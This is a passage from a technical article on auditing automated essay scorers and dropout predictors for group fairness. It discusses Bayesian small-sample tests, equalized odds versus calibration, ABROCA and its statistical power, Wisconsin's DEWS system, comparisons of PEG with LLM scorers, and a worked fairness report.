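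Bayesian methods are attractive for small groups because audits otherwise tend to leave these groups out. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* warns that some groups may have samples too small for any fairness assessment, and mentions work by Kwon and colleagues that uses empirical Bayes to estimate standardised mean differences for such groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) switches from a standard large-sample test to a Bayesian one when groups are small and outcomes are yes-or-no.

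*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (December 2025) combines empirical Bayes with loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of mistake. It reports better results than traditional approaches, partly because the method is robust to small samples.

A loss function replaces the question of whether a gap is significant with the question of which decision is likely to do less harm. Suppose that missing a gap above 0.25 points is three times as costly as a false alarm. The auditor should flag a prompt when

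3 × chance of a gap above the limit > 1 × chance of no such gap

which happens when the first chance is above 25%. In the table, this rule flags the prompts on phones and distance learning. An ordinary significance test would flag only distance learning, because the gap on phones is 1.6 standard errors from zero. Yet the two prompts are about equally likely to have a gap above the limit. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50% and neither prompt would be flagged.

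Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000), in *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection*, applied this reasoning to differential item functioning in tests. They replaced the standard sorting of questions into three categories with a rule that minimises expected loss. Their rule did better, especially in small samples, under what they considered reasonable assumptions about how serious each mistake is. Those assumptions are value judgements, and a testing company and a student may disagree about them.

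Partial pooling can also hide a real gap in a small group, because it treats an unusual result as partly luck. Suppose GPT-4o's true gap on summer projects were half a point, and the auditor observed exactly that. With the same average and weight as before, the estimate would be only 0.23 points, below the limit. If the prompt's wording gives a reason to expect a different gap, pulling the estimate toward the average of the other prompts is hard to justify. An auditor should therefore publish the observed gap and the number of students beside the pooled estimate, and have human raters score more essays on that prompt.

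## Testing yes-or-no predictions

Auditors of a dropout predictor can wait and see who drops out, so they don't need human scores. A flag and a dropout each count as 1, and no flag and a graduation each count as 0. The error is the prediction minus the outcome, so it still has a direction. A flagged student who graduates has an error of +1, called a false positive. It is the counterpart of over-scoring, because the model over-predicted the risk. A student who drops out without a flag has an error of −1, called a false negative, because the model under-predicted the risk.

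The rates for the two errors have different denominators:

- The false positive rate is the share of graduates whom the model had flagged.
- The false negative rate is the share of dropouts whom the model had not flagged.

Waiting for the outcome can make a correct prediction look wrong. If a flag leads to tutoring and the student graduates because of it, the audit counts the flag as a false positive.

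### Three definitions of a fair flag

Equalized odds requires both error rates to be the same in every group. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, write it as two conditions:

P(flag | dropped out, group) = P(flag | dropped out)

P(flag | graduated, group) = P(flag | graduated)

Equal precision requires flags to be right equally often. Precision is the share of flagged students who drop out.

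Calibration applies to models that give each student a probability. If a model is calibrated, 30% of the students with a predicted dropout risk of 30% drop out, and this holds in every group.

Equalized odds compares students with the same outcome, much as the CSD compares essays with the same human score. Equal precision and calibration compare students with the same prediction, as an admissions office would when it asks what a system score means for different applicants. The two kinds of test conflicted for essays because of the pull toward the mean. For flags, counting is enough to show the conflict.

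### Why the error rates must differ

Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B drop out. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the students who drop out, and 60% of the students it flags do drop out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dropouts | 400 | 200 |
| Dropouts flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Graduates flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 240/400 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
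| False negative rate | 160/400 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 160/600 = 27% | 80/800 = 10% |

In each group, the number of students the model flags equals the number who drop out, so the mean signed error is zero in both and the overall comparison shows no difference. But among students who go on to graduate, those in group A are nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

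No adjustment could avoid this while keeping the other figures. If p is a group's dropout rate, the model correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. Precision fixes how many wrong flags accompany each right one, and dividing by the share who graduate, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.27, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10. Only the first factor differs. Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, as part of a debate about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups have different outcome rates, an imperfect predictor with equal precision for both can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

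A developer can choose which measure differs. Holding group B's results fixed, the options for group A are:

| What is equal | Precision, group A | False negative rate, group A | False positive rate, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negatives | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Both error rates (equalized odds) | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Precision and false positives | 60% | 78% | 10% |

The second row requires a better model for group A. If nobody can build one, the developer could still get equalized odds by making the model worse for group B until it flagged 27% of that group's graduates and only 36% of its flags were right. The third row leaves 310 of group A's 400 dropouts without a flag.

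Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, which doesn't depend on any cut-off. If a model is calibrated in a group, its average predicted risk there equals the dropout rate, p. Let x be the average predicted risk of students who drop out and y that of students who graduate. Then

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

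If dropouts have an average predicted risk of 60% in both groups, the average for graduates must be 27% in group A and 10% in group B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the groups have the same dropout rate or prediction is perfect, with every dropout given a risk of 100% and every graduate a risk of 0%. Even approximate versions of the three conditions require nearly equal dropout rates or nearly perfect prediction.

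### Choosing between them

Dunkelau and Duong recommend equalized odds for predicting academic performance. Everyone wants the favourable decision in lending or hiring, but students who will graduate anyway gain little from being flagged as at risk, while those who will drop out need the flag. A correct prediction is therefore the favourable result for both kinds of student. If more students in a disadvantaged group are at risk, equalized odds also directs more help to that group.

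Their argument assumes that differences in recorded outcomes are real. They accept that grading can be biased, but argue that a predictor should take grades as given because grades, once recorded, determine who qualifies for a degree. A model that satisfied equalized odds on biased grades would reproduce the bias, just as the essay scorer reproduced its raters' bias.

Equalized odds usually requires a different cut-off for each group, which may be illegal. Error rates also depend on how risk is distributed within a group, as well as on how the model treats students. A group with many students just above the cut-off will have many false positives even if every predicted risk is correct and everyone faces the same cut-off.

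Fairness tests disagreed on Danish data. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, used school grades and other records to predict whether college applicants would complete their degrees. For every model and attribute, they found no significant evidence that completion rates differed between groups among applicants with the same prediction. But error rates differed between groups for nearly every combination of model and attribute, mostly to the disadvantage of historically disadvantaged groups and, unusually, of men. The researchers had in mind a system that would rank applicants for admission, where a wrong prediction of dropout could deny someone a college place. In a school warning system, the same error might lead to some unneeded tutoring.

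### ABROCA

Error rates depend on the cut-off, and schools may choose different cut-offs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dropouts correctly flagged against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher risk score than a randomly chosen graduate. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks students no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every dropout above every graduate.

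Comparing two groups' AUCs can hide differences that cancel. Suppose the model can catch these shares of each group's dropouts, with straight lines between the points:

| False positive rate | Dropouts caught, group A | Dropouts caught, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 70% | 80% |

Group A's curve bends at the first point and group B's at the second. Both AUCs are 0.70, but the model serves group A better at strict cut-offs and group B better at lenient ones. ABROCA, which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019, measures the area between the curves and ignores which is higher:

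ABROCA = ∫ |ROC of group A − ROC of group B|

Here it is 0.067, made up of 0.033 on each side of the crossing.

A group's ROC curve depends only on how the model ranks the students within that group. If a developer added 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of everyone in group B, their ranking would stay the same and so would ABROCA, but a school with a fixed cut-off would flag many more of them. A low ABROCA is therefore weak evidence that a common cut-off treats the groups alike.

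### Positive values by chance

ABROCA can't be negative, and two samples of students almost never produce identical ROC curves, so even a perfectly fair model almost always gets a positive value. Unsigned averages of MAED have the same weakness.

Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured the size of this effect. They simulated two equally large groups for which the model had the same true AUC of 0.8, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the data and calculated ABROCA on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The correct ABROCA was always zero, but the median was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, the lower end of the middle 95% of values was 0.03, so a researcher who checked only whether the interval excluded zero would have found bias in a fair model. Values were higher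 when 90% of cases belonged to one group or had the same outcome, and highest when both were true, as they often are in dropout data.

The simulations also weaken the main argument for ABROCA. When the groups' AUCs differ substantially, ABROCA converges on the difference between them. It adds information only when the groups' ROC curves cross, which is also when chance inflates it most.

In a follow-up paper, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) looked for a standard distribution that would supply p-values for ABROCA. None that he tried fit, so he proposed a randomization test, which, like the correction for overlapping tests, shuffles the group labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger ABROCA than the real labels do.

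The test limits false alarms, but its power is low. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, it reached 80% power only for AUC gaps of at least 0.1, such as 0.8 for one group and 0.7 for the other. For gaps of 0.05 or less, power stayed well below 80% even with 2,000 cases. Power was also low for a gap of 0.1 with 2,000 cases when either the groups or the outcomes were split 90 to 10. If both are split that way, the smaller group has 200 students, and only about 20 of them have the rarer outcome. A nonsignificant ABROCA from a single school district is therefore very weak evidence of fairness.

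Shuffling group labels across all students also evens out the groups' dropout rates, which changes how much ABROCA varies by chance. An auditor can avoid this by shuffling the labels separately among dropouts and among graduates, so that each group keeps its actual number of each.

### Forty-four tests of knowledge tracing

Knowledge-tracing models use a student's past answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. Tutoring software relies on them to decide when a student has mastered a skill. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues audited four such models and applied a randomization test to every ABROCA. They used 15.9 million answers to maths questions from Eedi, a British learning platform, and about 167,000 assessment results from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. They ran 44 tests, covering eleven group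 comparisons for each model. They shuffled labels by student and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 44 results.

| Comparison | ABROCA, range over four models | Significant at 5% | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi: eligible for free school meals or not | 0.018–0.023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Open University: women and men | 0.015–0.019 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Open University: over 35 or not | 0.014–0.017 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

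Differences by area deprivation, disability and earlier education at the Open University were not significant for any model. On Eedi, only AKT, the most accurate model, had age differences that remained significant. Its gender gap on Eedi must have remained significant too, since a result at the Open University with the same p-value, 0.010, did. But the gap's ABROCA was only 0.004, so the test detected a difference that hardly matters because it had more than two million answers to work with.

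Dang and colleagues shuffled the labels 200 times for each test, so no p-value could fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. Bonferroni's threshold for 44 tests is 0.0011, which no result could have met, however large the gap. Even under Benjamini-Hochberg, a result with the minimum p-value is significant only if at least four others also have it. A single large gap in an otherwise fair set of models would therefore have gone undetected under either correction. For Bonferroni, an auditor planning 44 tests needs at least 879 shuffles for each, and preferably several thousand.

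The free-school-meals result also shows that ABROCA can miss a gap at a particular cut-off. The area between the curves was about 0.02, but at a cut-off of 50% the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 9 percentage points. Eligible pupils answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the others. A model that predicts lower success for eligible pupils on average will put the two groups at different points on nearly the same curve when both have the same cut-off. For each model, ABROCA also equalled the difference in AUC to three decimal places. The AUC difference is simpler, and its sign shows that the models ranked eligible pupils' answers less accurately.

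At the Open University, the verdict on gender depended on what counted as success. The official pass mark is 40, but about 96% of results reach it, which leaves few failures to predict. The researchers therefore used 70, then repeated the audit at 40 and 60:

- At 40, ABROCA for gender was 0.032 to 0.039 and significant for all four models before correction.
- At 60, it was 0.007 to 0.014 and not significant for any.
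- At 70, it was 0.015 to 0.019 and significant for all four before correction.

Area deprivation was significant for all four models at a pass mark of 40, but for none at 70. Someone who chose the pass mark after seeing these results could have chosen which conclusion to report.

AKT's ABROCA for free school meals was 0.005 higher than the other models', a small but statistically clear difference. When the researchers removed the part of AKT that learns how difficult each question is, the extra gap disappeared, along with nearly all of the model's advantage in accuracy. AKT's overall AUC was at least 4 points higher than the other models', while the gap between groups grew by half a point. Predictions for eligible pupils therefore almost certainly improved too, but by less than those for other pupils. The researchers' statement that disadvantaged pupils "pay part of the bill" for the improvement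 seems too strong.

Some single topics also had larger gaps than maths as a whole. Among 195 skills, the median ABROCA for free school meals was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance at those sample sizes, and the highest was 0.122. After correction, the gaps in 39 skills remained significant. That count is probably too high, because the tests shuffled answers instead of pupils, which treated each pupil's answers as independent.

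### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for its public schools. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 features that included test scores, discipline records, family income and race. DEWS labeled a student "high risk" if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5 out of 100, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

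Two outside groups examined the system. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) summarises the work of journalists who obtained unpublished state research and ten years of district data. For *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) had the state's data on about 215,000 eighth-graders with known outcomes. They shared early findings with the journalists.

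| Question | The Markup | Perdomo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Were high-risk labels right? | Wrong nearly three quarters of the time | Under 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, against 97% of low-risk students, so the system sorted students accurately |
| Did errors differ by race? | Wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students | At equal risk, White students looked riskier than non-White students |
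| Did labels raise graduation rates? | No effect | Perhaps by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12 |

The first row gives nearly the same fact twice. Most students labelled high risk graduated, but they were about ten times as likely as low-risk students to fail to graduate. The label didn't mean that a student would probably drop out, because the state's rule put students with a 70% chance of graduating in the high-risk group. Even if every prediction were exact, seven in ten of those students would graduate. About 11% of students were labelled high risk, so the rounded figures imply that the label applied to roughly half of those who failed to graduate on time and 8% of those who graduated on time.

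The two accounts appear to contradict each other on race. Perdomo and colleagues compared students with the same actual graduation rate. Where that rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 35 and non-White students about 60. DEWS underestimated both groups' chances of graduating, but it underestimated White students' chances more. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would have reached White students before equally at-risk non-White students.

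The Markup's finding fits the false positive rate, the share of eventual graduates who were labeled high risk. It can hardly be the share of labels that were wrong, because at any given score non-White students graduated less often than White students. In the year before the investigation, 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students. A group with more students at risk also has more students near the cut-off who go on to graduate.

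Both findings can therefore be true, and fixing one problem would worsen the other. Correcting the scores would raise White students' predicted chances of graduating by more than non-White students'. If the state then labelled the same number of students as before, more of the labels would go to non-White students, including some who were going to graduate, which would raise non-White students' false positive rate.

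Which problem is worse depends on what a label did to a student. If labels brought counselling and tutoring, non-White students lost by being further down the list, but if labels mainly lowered teachers' expectations, those students lost by getting more of them. The Markup found some evidence of the second. Students called the labels stigmatising, and middle schools in Racine once used the scores to select students for a programme that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom. A superintendent said the state "just handed us the data" and left schools to work out how to use it. The state kept no systematic records of how schools responded, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

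To estimate the effect of a label, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below the high-risk cut-off with students just above it, who were otherwise nearly identical. Only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off, so the interval is wide. The result is compatible with no effect but also with a gain of 12 points, so it doesn't show that labels had no effect. If labels added 5 points for everyone who got one, a few of the apparent false positives were students the system had helped.

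The researchers also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11% of students ranked most at risk by each model, 61% graduated on time in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. They argue that extra help would do about as much good in either group, since neither was close to certain to graduate. The second model needs no data on a student's own race or family income, but it misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of students were outside its high-risk group even though the first model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

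The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction described the withdrawal as a pause while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. On its website, it told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropout. Local methods would be much harder to audit because most districts have too few students. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade and more than 400 districts, so an average district has around 160 students per grade. At the state's graduation rate of about 90%, only about 16 of them would fail to graduate on time, which is too few to compare error rates between groups.

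## Choosing a scorer and reporting a mixed verdict

Whether Wisconsin's dropout warnings harmed non-White students depended on how schools used the warnings. The effect of essay scores also depends on their use, so when two fairness measures rank a pair of scorers differently, the auditor needs to know what the scores are for.

### Matching the measure to the use

Suppose a university uses essay scores to choose between applicants from many countries. Applicants who write equally well should have the same chance, so the main measure is the same-score gap, corrected for rating noise if enough essays have two human scores. When a scorer fails this test, some applicants lose places to people who write no better. But a scorer can pass and still pull down the average of a high-scoring group, in which case admissions staff who see only the system scores will underestimate that group.

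A state that replaces its raters with a scorer may care more about averages, in which case the main measure is the overall gap in signed error. If the state publishes the average score of English learners every year and the new scorer over-scores them by 0.1 points, the increase will look like an improvement in teaching. English learners may then lose support because they seem to be catching up. A developer can close the overall gap by pulling each student's score toward the average of their own group, as the ETS scorer with a separate regression for each language did. But this under-scores strong writers in low-scoring groups, so the state should limit the same-score gap too.

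For classroom feedback, the size of the errors matters most, and the MAED and OSA compare it between groups. A teacher can overrule a wrong score, and nobody loses a place because of it. The direction of the errors still matters a little, because a student whose draft is scored too high has less reason to revise it.

People sometimes use scores for purposes other than the one they were tested for. Rivedal's *Educators weigh promise, risks of AI scoring tools for writing* describes a study in which American teachers had mixed views on automated scoring and feedback for young multilingual learners. Schools use tests from WIDA, an organisation that assesses such students, to decide who needs support with English. A scorer good enough for classroom practice would need a same-score test before a school used it for that decision.

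An auditor choosing between scorers can name the main measure before seeing any results, set a limit for it, and set looser limits for the others. After discarding the scorers that exceed a limit, the auditor can pick the one with the smallest errors for the group it scores least accurately. The last step matters because a scorer that treats two groups equally may be equally inaccurate for both.

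### PEG and three language models

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared four scorers on 541 essays by American third and fourth graders. About 40% of the writers were English learners. The children read short texts and explained why national parks matter or how crabs live. Trained raters gave each essay 1 to 5 points on each of six traits, such as organisation and word choice, for a total between 6 and 30.

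One scorer was PEG (Project Essay Grade), a descendant of a program from 1966. It now combines more than 800 features of the text with deep learning, and its developers trained it on earlier essays from the same grades. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, the company that owns PEG. The other scorers were the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which their makers have since replaced. The language models' scores depended heavily on the instruction. GPT-4o's agreement with the raters (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.46 when the instruction gave only the task and the rubric, and 0.72 when it also described the role of an experienced rater and included five scored essays. Huang and Wilson tested fairness only on scores produced with the fuller instruction.

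The table gives the results for the total score. The gaps are English learners minus other students, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| | PEG | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English learners | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Agreement, other students | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gap in squared error ("OSA") | +6.29* | −0.08 | +0.66 | +1.50 |
| Gap in error ("OSD") | +0.69* | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
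| CSD | 0.6% | 1.0%* | 0.9%* | 1.6%* |

PEG failed the first two fairness tests and passed the CSD, while all three language models did the opposite. The six traits show much the same pattern. PEG had eight significant results on the first two measures and none on the CSD. The language models had one in total on the first two measures and five each on the CSD. The study ran 84 of these tests (four scorers, three measures and seven scores) and mentions no correction for multiple testing. It found 29 significant results, compared with the roughly four that chance would produce.

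The "OSD" row is hard to interpret. Huang and Wilson write that they used the absolute difference, |S − H|, which would make it an MAED. PEG's errors would then be 0.69 points larger for English learners, but we wouldn't know whether its scores were too high or too low. Some of the figures look more like signed errors, though. For Claude's organisation scores, the mean squared error was 0.04 higher for English learners, while the "OSD" was 0.12 lower. If those scores were whole numbers and none was off by more than two points, absolute errors could produce both figures only if two-point errors were 8 percentage points more common for English learners than for other students, and one-point errors 28 percentage points less common. A slight tendency to score English learners lower would explain both figures much more simply.

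If the errors were signed, the table again shows a conflict between overall and same-score tests. PEG over-scored English learners by 0.69 points relative to other students, which the pull toward the mean would produce if raters gave English learners lower scores. The same pull should have raised the language models' scores for English learners, yet the models' overall gaps were slightly negative. The language models therefore probably gave English learners lower scores than other students with the same rater scores. The mean signed error for each group would have settled this.

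The reversal is also less sharp than it looks from the asterisks. Being an English learner explained 0.6% of the variance for PEG, which passed, and 0.9% for Gemini, which failed. Only a test of the difference between their gaps could show that the two scorers differ.

PEG's errors were much larger for English learners than for other students, but it agreed with the raters on English learners' essays at least as well as any of the language models did. For classroom feedback, a district that switched to GPT-4o because of that gap would probably not have given English learners better scores, and it would have given other students worse ones. For placing students in courses, the CSD matters more, and it gives only weak grounds for preferring PEG to GPT-4o or Gemini.

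### Equal rates at the top of the scale

The risk of choosing a scorer for its small gaps is clearest with rare scores. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* applied equalized odds to each score from 1 to 6, comparing GPT-4o-mini with a trained scorer that used measured features of the text. For example, a scorer passes the test for a score of 4 if girls and boys whose essays deserved a 4 were equally likely to get one, and girls and boys whose essays didn't were equally likely to get one by mistake.

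The table shows the disparity between boys and girls on two topics, where 0 means no difference.

| Topic and human score | GPT-4o-mini | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance learning, 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Distance learning, 5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Seeking multiple opinions, 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Seeking multiple opinions, 5 | 0 | 0.62 |

Which scorer looks fairer depends on the topic and the score. In the published results, GPT-4o-mini had a disparity of exactly 0 for the score of 6 on all nine topics. The study found that the model was poor at recognising the best and worst essays, so the most likely explanation is that it hardly ever gave a 6. If no girl or boy gets a 6, both groups have the same chance of getting one, and the disparity is 0. An auditor should publish how often a scorer gives each score in each group, along with the disparity.

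### Three designs for one writing task

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to use OSA, OSD and CSD to compare different designs of essay scorer. Each scorer rated how well students used evidence from an article they had read. The feature-based scorer used measured properties of the text, the neural one learned directly from the words, and the hybrid did both.

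*Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2022) summarises a test of the three designs on 735 essays that two raters had scored. Black students had written 68% of the essays, boys 48%, and students from low-income families 55%. The designs had different biases, so the measures didn't all identify the same problem. The hybrid looked fairest because its only significant bias was for gender, on OSA.

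Counting significant results is a rough way to rank designs, because each design was tested nine times, using three measures for each of three ways of dividing the students. If the tests were independent, a perfectly fair scorer would have a 37% chance of failing at least one. The hybrid's one failure, on gender, could be chance, although gender was also the weak point of the study as a whole. For race, the study compared Black students with everyone else because no other group was large enough to test separately, so it could not show how fair the scorers were to Hispanic or Native American students.

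The gender result plausibly arose because boys wrote significantly shorter essays and word count was one of the features. When the researchers removed word count, gender fairness improved and accuracy fell, as also happened with the ETS speech scorer that used fewer features. Whether to remove it depends on the construct, which here is the use of evidence. Length is hard to defend as part of that construct, because a student can support a claim well in a few sentences. But longer essays tend to contain more evidence, and a scorer without word count makes larger errors for both girls and boys.

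The scorer was part of eRevise, a program that helps students revise their drafts. eRevise chose its feedback messages using the number of pieces of evidence in an essay and how specific they were, not the essay's score. A student with too few pieces saw advice to use more evidence from the article. Testing the score for fairness therefore reveals little about whether the advice was fair. To test the advice, an auditor would have people read a sample of essays and mark which message each one needed, then compare how often each group got the wrong message.

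Wang and colleagues report that more than a third of the teachers gave no help while students worked with the program. Scores improved more in classes where teachers gave substantial help, and most for the students who asked for it. The study had no comparison group and teachers chose how much to help, so the help may not have caused the improvement. But even if the messages are equally accurate for every group, students whose teachers don't help them have nobody to correct a wrong message.

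### When all three measures agree

By contrast, the French certification study from June 2026, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, found no bias in any scorer on its full collection, whether measured by OSA, OSD or CSD. The essays came from a test that places people on a six-level European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2.

Agreement was likely in this study for two reasons. First, the scorers were accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the human scores. By the formula for a scorer that ignores language, the pull toward the mean would produce an OSD of only about a fifth of the variance in human scores that language explains. For the ETS speech scorer, with a correlation of 0.71, the figure is about a half. Second, the researchers balanced levels and languages when they selected the essays. If that gave each language a similar mix of levels, there was little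 gap in human scores between languages for the pull to shrink.

The selection may also have made the essays easier to score. The researchers kept an essay only if both raters gave it the same level, or if at least one of them gave it the level the person had earned over the whole test. If raters disagreed more often about one group's writing, that group lost more of its hard-to-score essays.

On the 791 remaining essays where the raters were two levels apart, the measures no longer agreed. Besides the small language biases already mentioned, one scorer had a task bias on OSA (0.10) and three others had a task bias on OSD (0.11 to 0.13).

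These figures may be mostly chance. The researchers trained each design ten times and tested each version on a different tenth of the essays, which would leave about 79 disputed essays per version. Unless they reported adjusted R squared, group membership would explain about 9% of the variance by chance alone with 79 essays and the eight language categories used for sampling. The task bias appeared in only one of the ten versions. The researchers also tested the scorers on 961 essays chosen to resemble the test's real candidates, each scored by at least nine raters, and found no bias on any measure.

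The study's most severe scoring errors don't show up in any group comparison. One person had typed "è" for nearly every "e". Human readers easily understood the text and placed it at B1 or B2, but a scorer put it at A1. The researchers suggest that a keyboard problem or an unrecorded eye condition may have been the cause. Since no column in the data identifies such people, an auditor can find them only by reading the essays with the largest scoring errors.

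### Limits in guidelines and testing programmes

Auditors take several of their numerical limits from the 2012 ETS framework. Besides the SMD limits, these include a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70 between system and human scores, and a kappa no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* notes that the framework recommends no specific method for checking the effects on different groups.

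The French scorers meet both agreement limits. Their kappa against the human scores is 0.88 or 0.89, compared with 0.83 between the two human raters. In Huang and Wilson's study, two raters agreed at 0.91, though on only 57 essays. PEG's 0.76 and GPT-4o's 0.72 are above 0.70 but miss the second limit, while Claude and Gemini miss both. The first limit would rule out all four scorers if applied to English learners alone, since the highest kappa for that group was PEG's 0.69. That test is a little strict, because kappa also falls when a group's scores are close together. GPT-4o's squared errors were about the same size for both groups, yet its kappa was 0.07 lower for English learners.

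Testing programmes also have their own rules. Texas uses the framework's SMD limit of 0.15 for the whole sample. France Éducation international, which runs the French test, has two people rate every essay and calls in a third if their ratings are more than one level apart. It has begun to use a scoring engine alongside its human raters. If the same rule applied when the engine and a rater disagreed, it would catch the essay full of "è"s, which a limit on group averages would miss.

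Laws on discrimination or automated decisions may require something else, so an auditor should find out which ones apply where the students live before setting limits.

### A report for a scorer with mixed results

A fairness report should contain enough information for readers who would use the scorer differently to reach a different verdict. Suppose a district wants to admit students to an advanced writing course if an automated scorer gives their essay at least 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 6. The table is a complete report on an invented scorer. Each pair of figures lists English learners first and other students second, and each gap is the first figure minus the second.

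| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Use | Admission to an advanced writing course |
| Groups | 600 English learners and 2,400 other students, spread evenly over four prompts |
| Human scores | Averages of 2.7 and 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group |
| Reliability of human scores | 0.85 in each group, from 600 essays with two independent ratings |
| Limits, set in advance | 0.10 points in either direction for each tested gap |
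| Tests and correction | Three tests with Bonferroni's correction, so the intervals are 98.3% intervals |
| Signed error | Averages of +0.01 and +0.04; gap of −0.03 (−0.09 to +0.03) |
| Absolute error | Averages of 0.47 and 0.47; gap of 0.00 (−0.04 to +0.04) |
| Gap at the same human score | −0.30 (−0.36 to −0.24), not tested against the limit |
| Gap at the same true score (main measure) | −0.19 (−0.25 to −0.12) |
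| Main measure by prompt | −0.12 to −0.25, with no significant variation (p = 0.4) |
| Effect at the cut-off | Of students with a true score of 4, an estimated 76% and 88% qualify |

The scorer's overall gap is small because two effects nearly cancel. Within each group, its scores rise by only 0.7 points for each extra point the raters give. This pull toward the mean raises English learners' scores by 0.27 points relative to other students' scores, while the gap at the same human score lowers them by 0.30. Rating noise accounts for about a third of the same-score gap, so the report tests the corrected figure. The correction uses the double-scored essays, and the row above shows the uncorrected gap.

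The last row turns the gap into places on the course. A difference of 0.19 points sounds minor on a six-point scale, but among students who write well enough for a 4, it nearly doubles the share who miss the cut-off, from 12% to 24%. The report's verdict could read:

> The average gap between English learners and other students is close to the same in the scorer's scores as in the raters', but the scorer gives English learners about 0.2 points less than other students whose writing raters would judge equally good. The district should use it to decide admission to the advanced writing course only if human raters also score the essays of students near or below the cut-off.

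The second sentence mentions students below the cut-off because they include the English learners the scorer under-scored. If raters checked only admitted students, they would never see those learners' essays.

"The scorer passed two of three fairness tests" would also be accurate, but it would give the district no reason to hesitate. A state that only wanted to publish group averages could reasonably accept the scorer based on the same table, since the whole interval for the signed gap is within the limit. The scorer would probably also pass the fairness check in Debelak and Ziegler's framework, so a programme using that framework would need to add a same-score comparison for any test that decides who gets a place.
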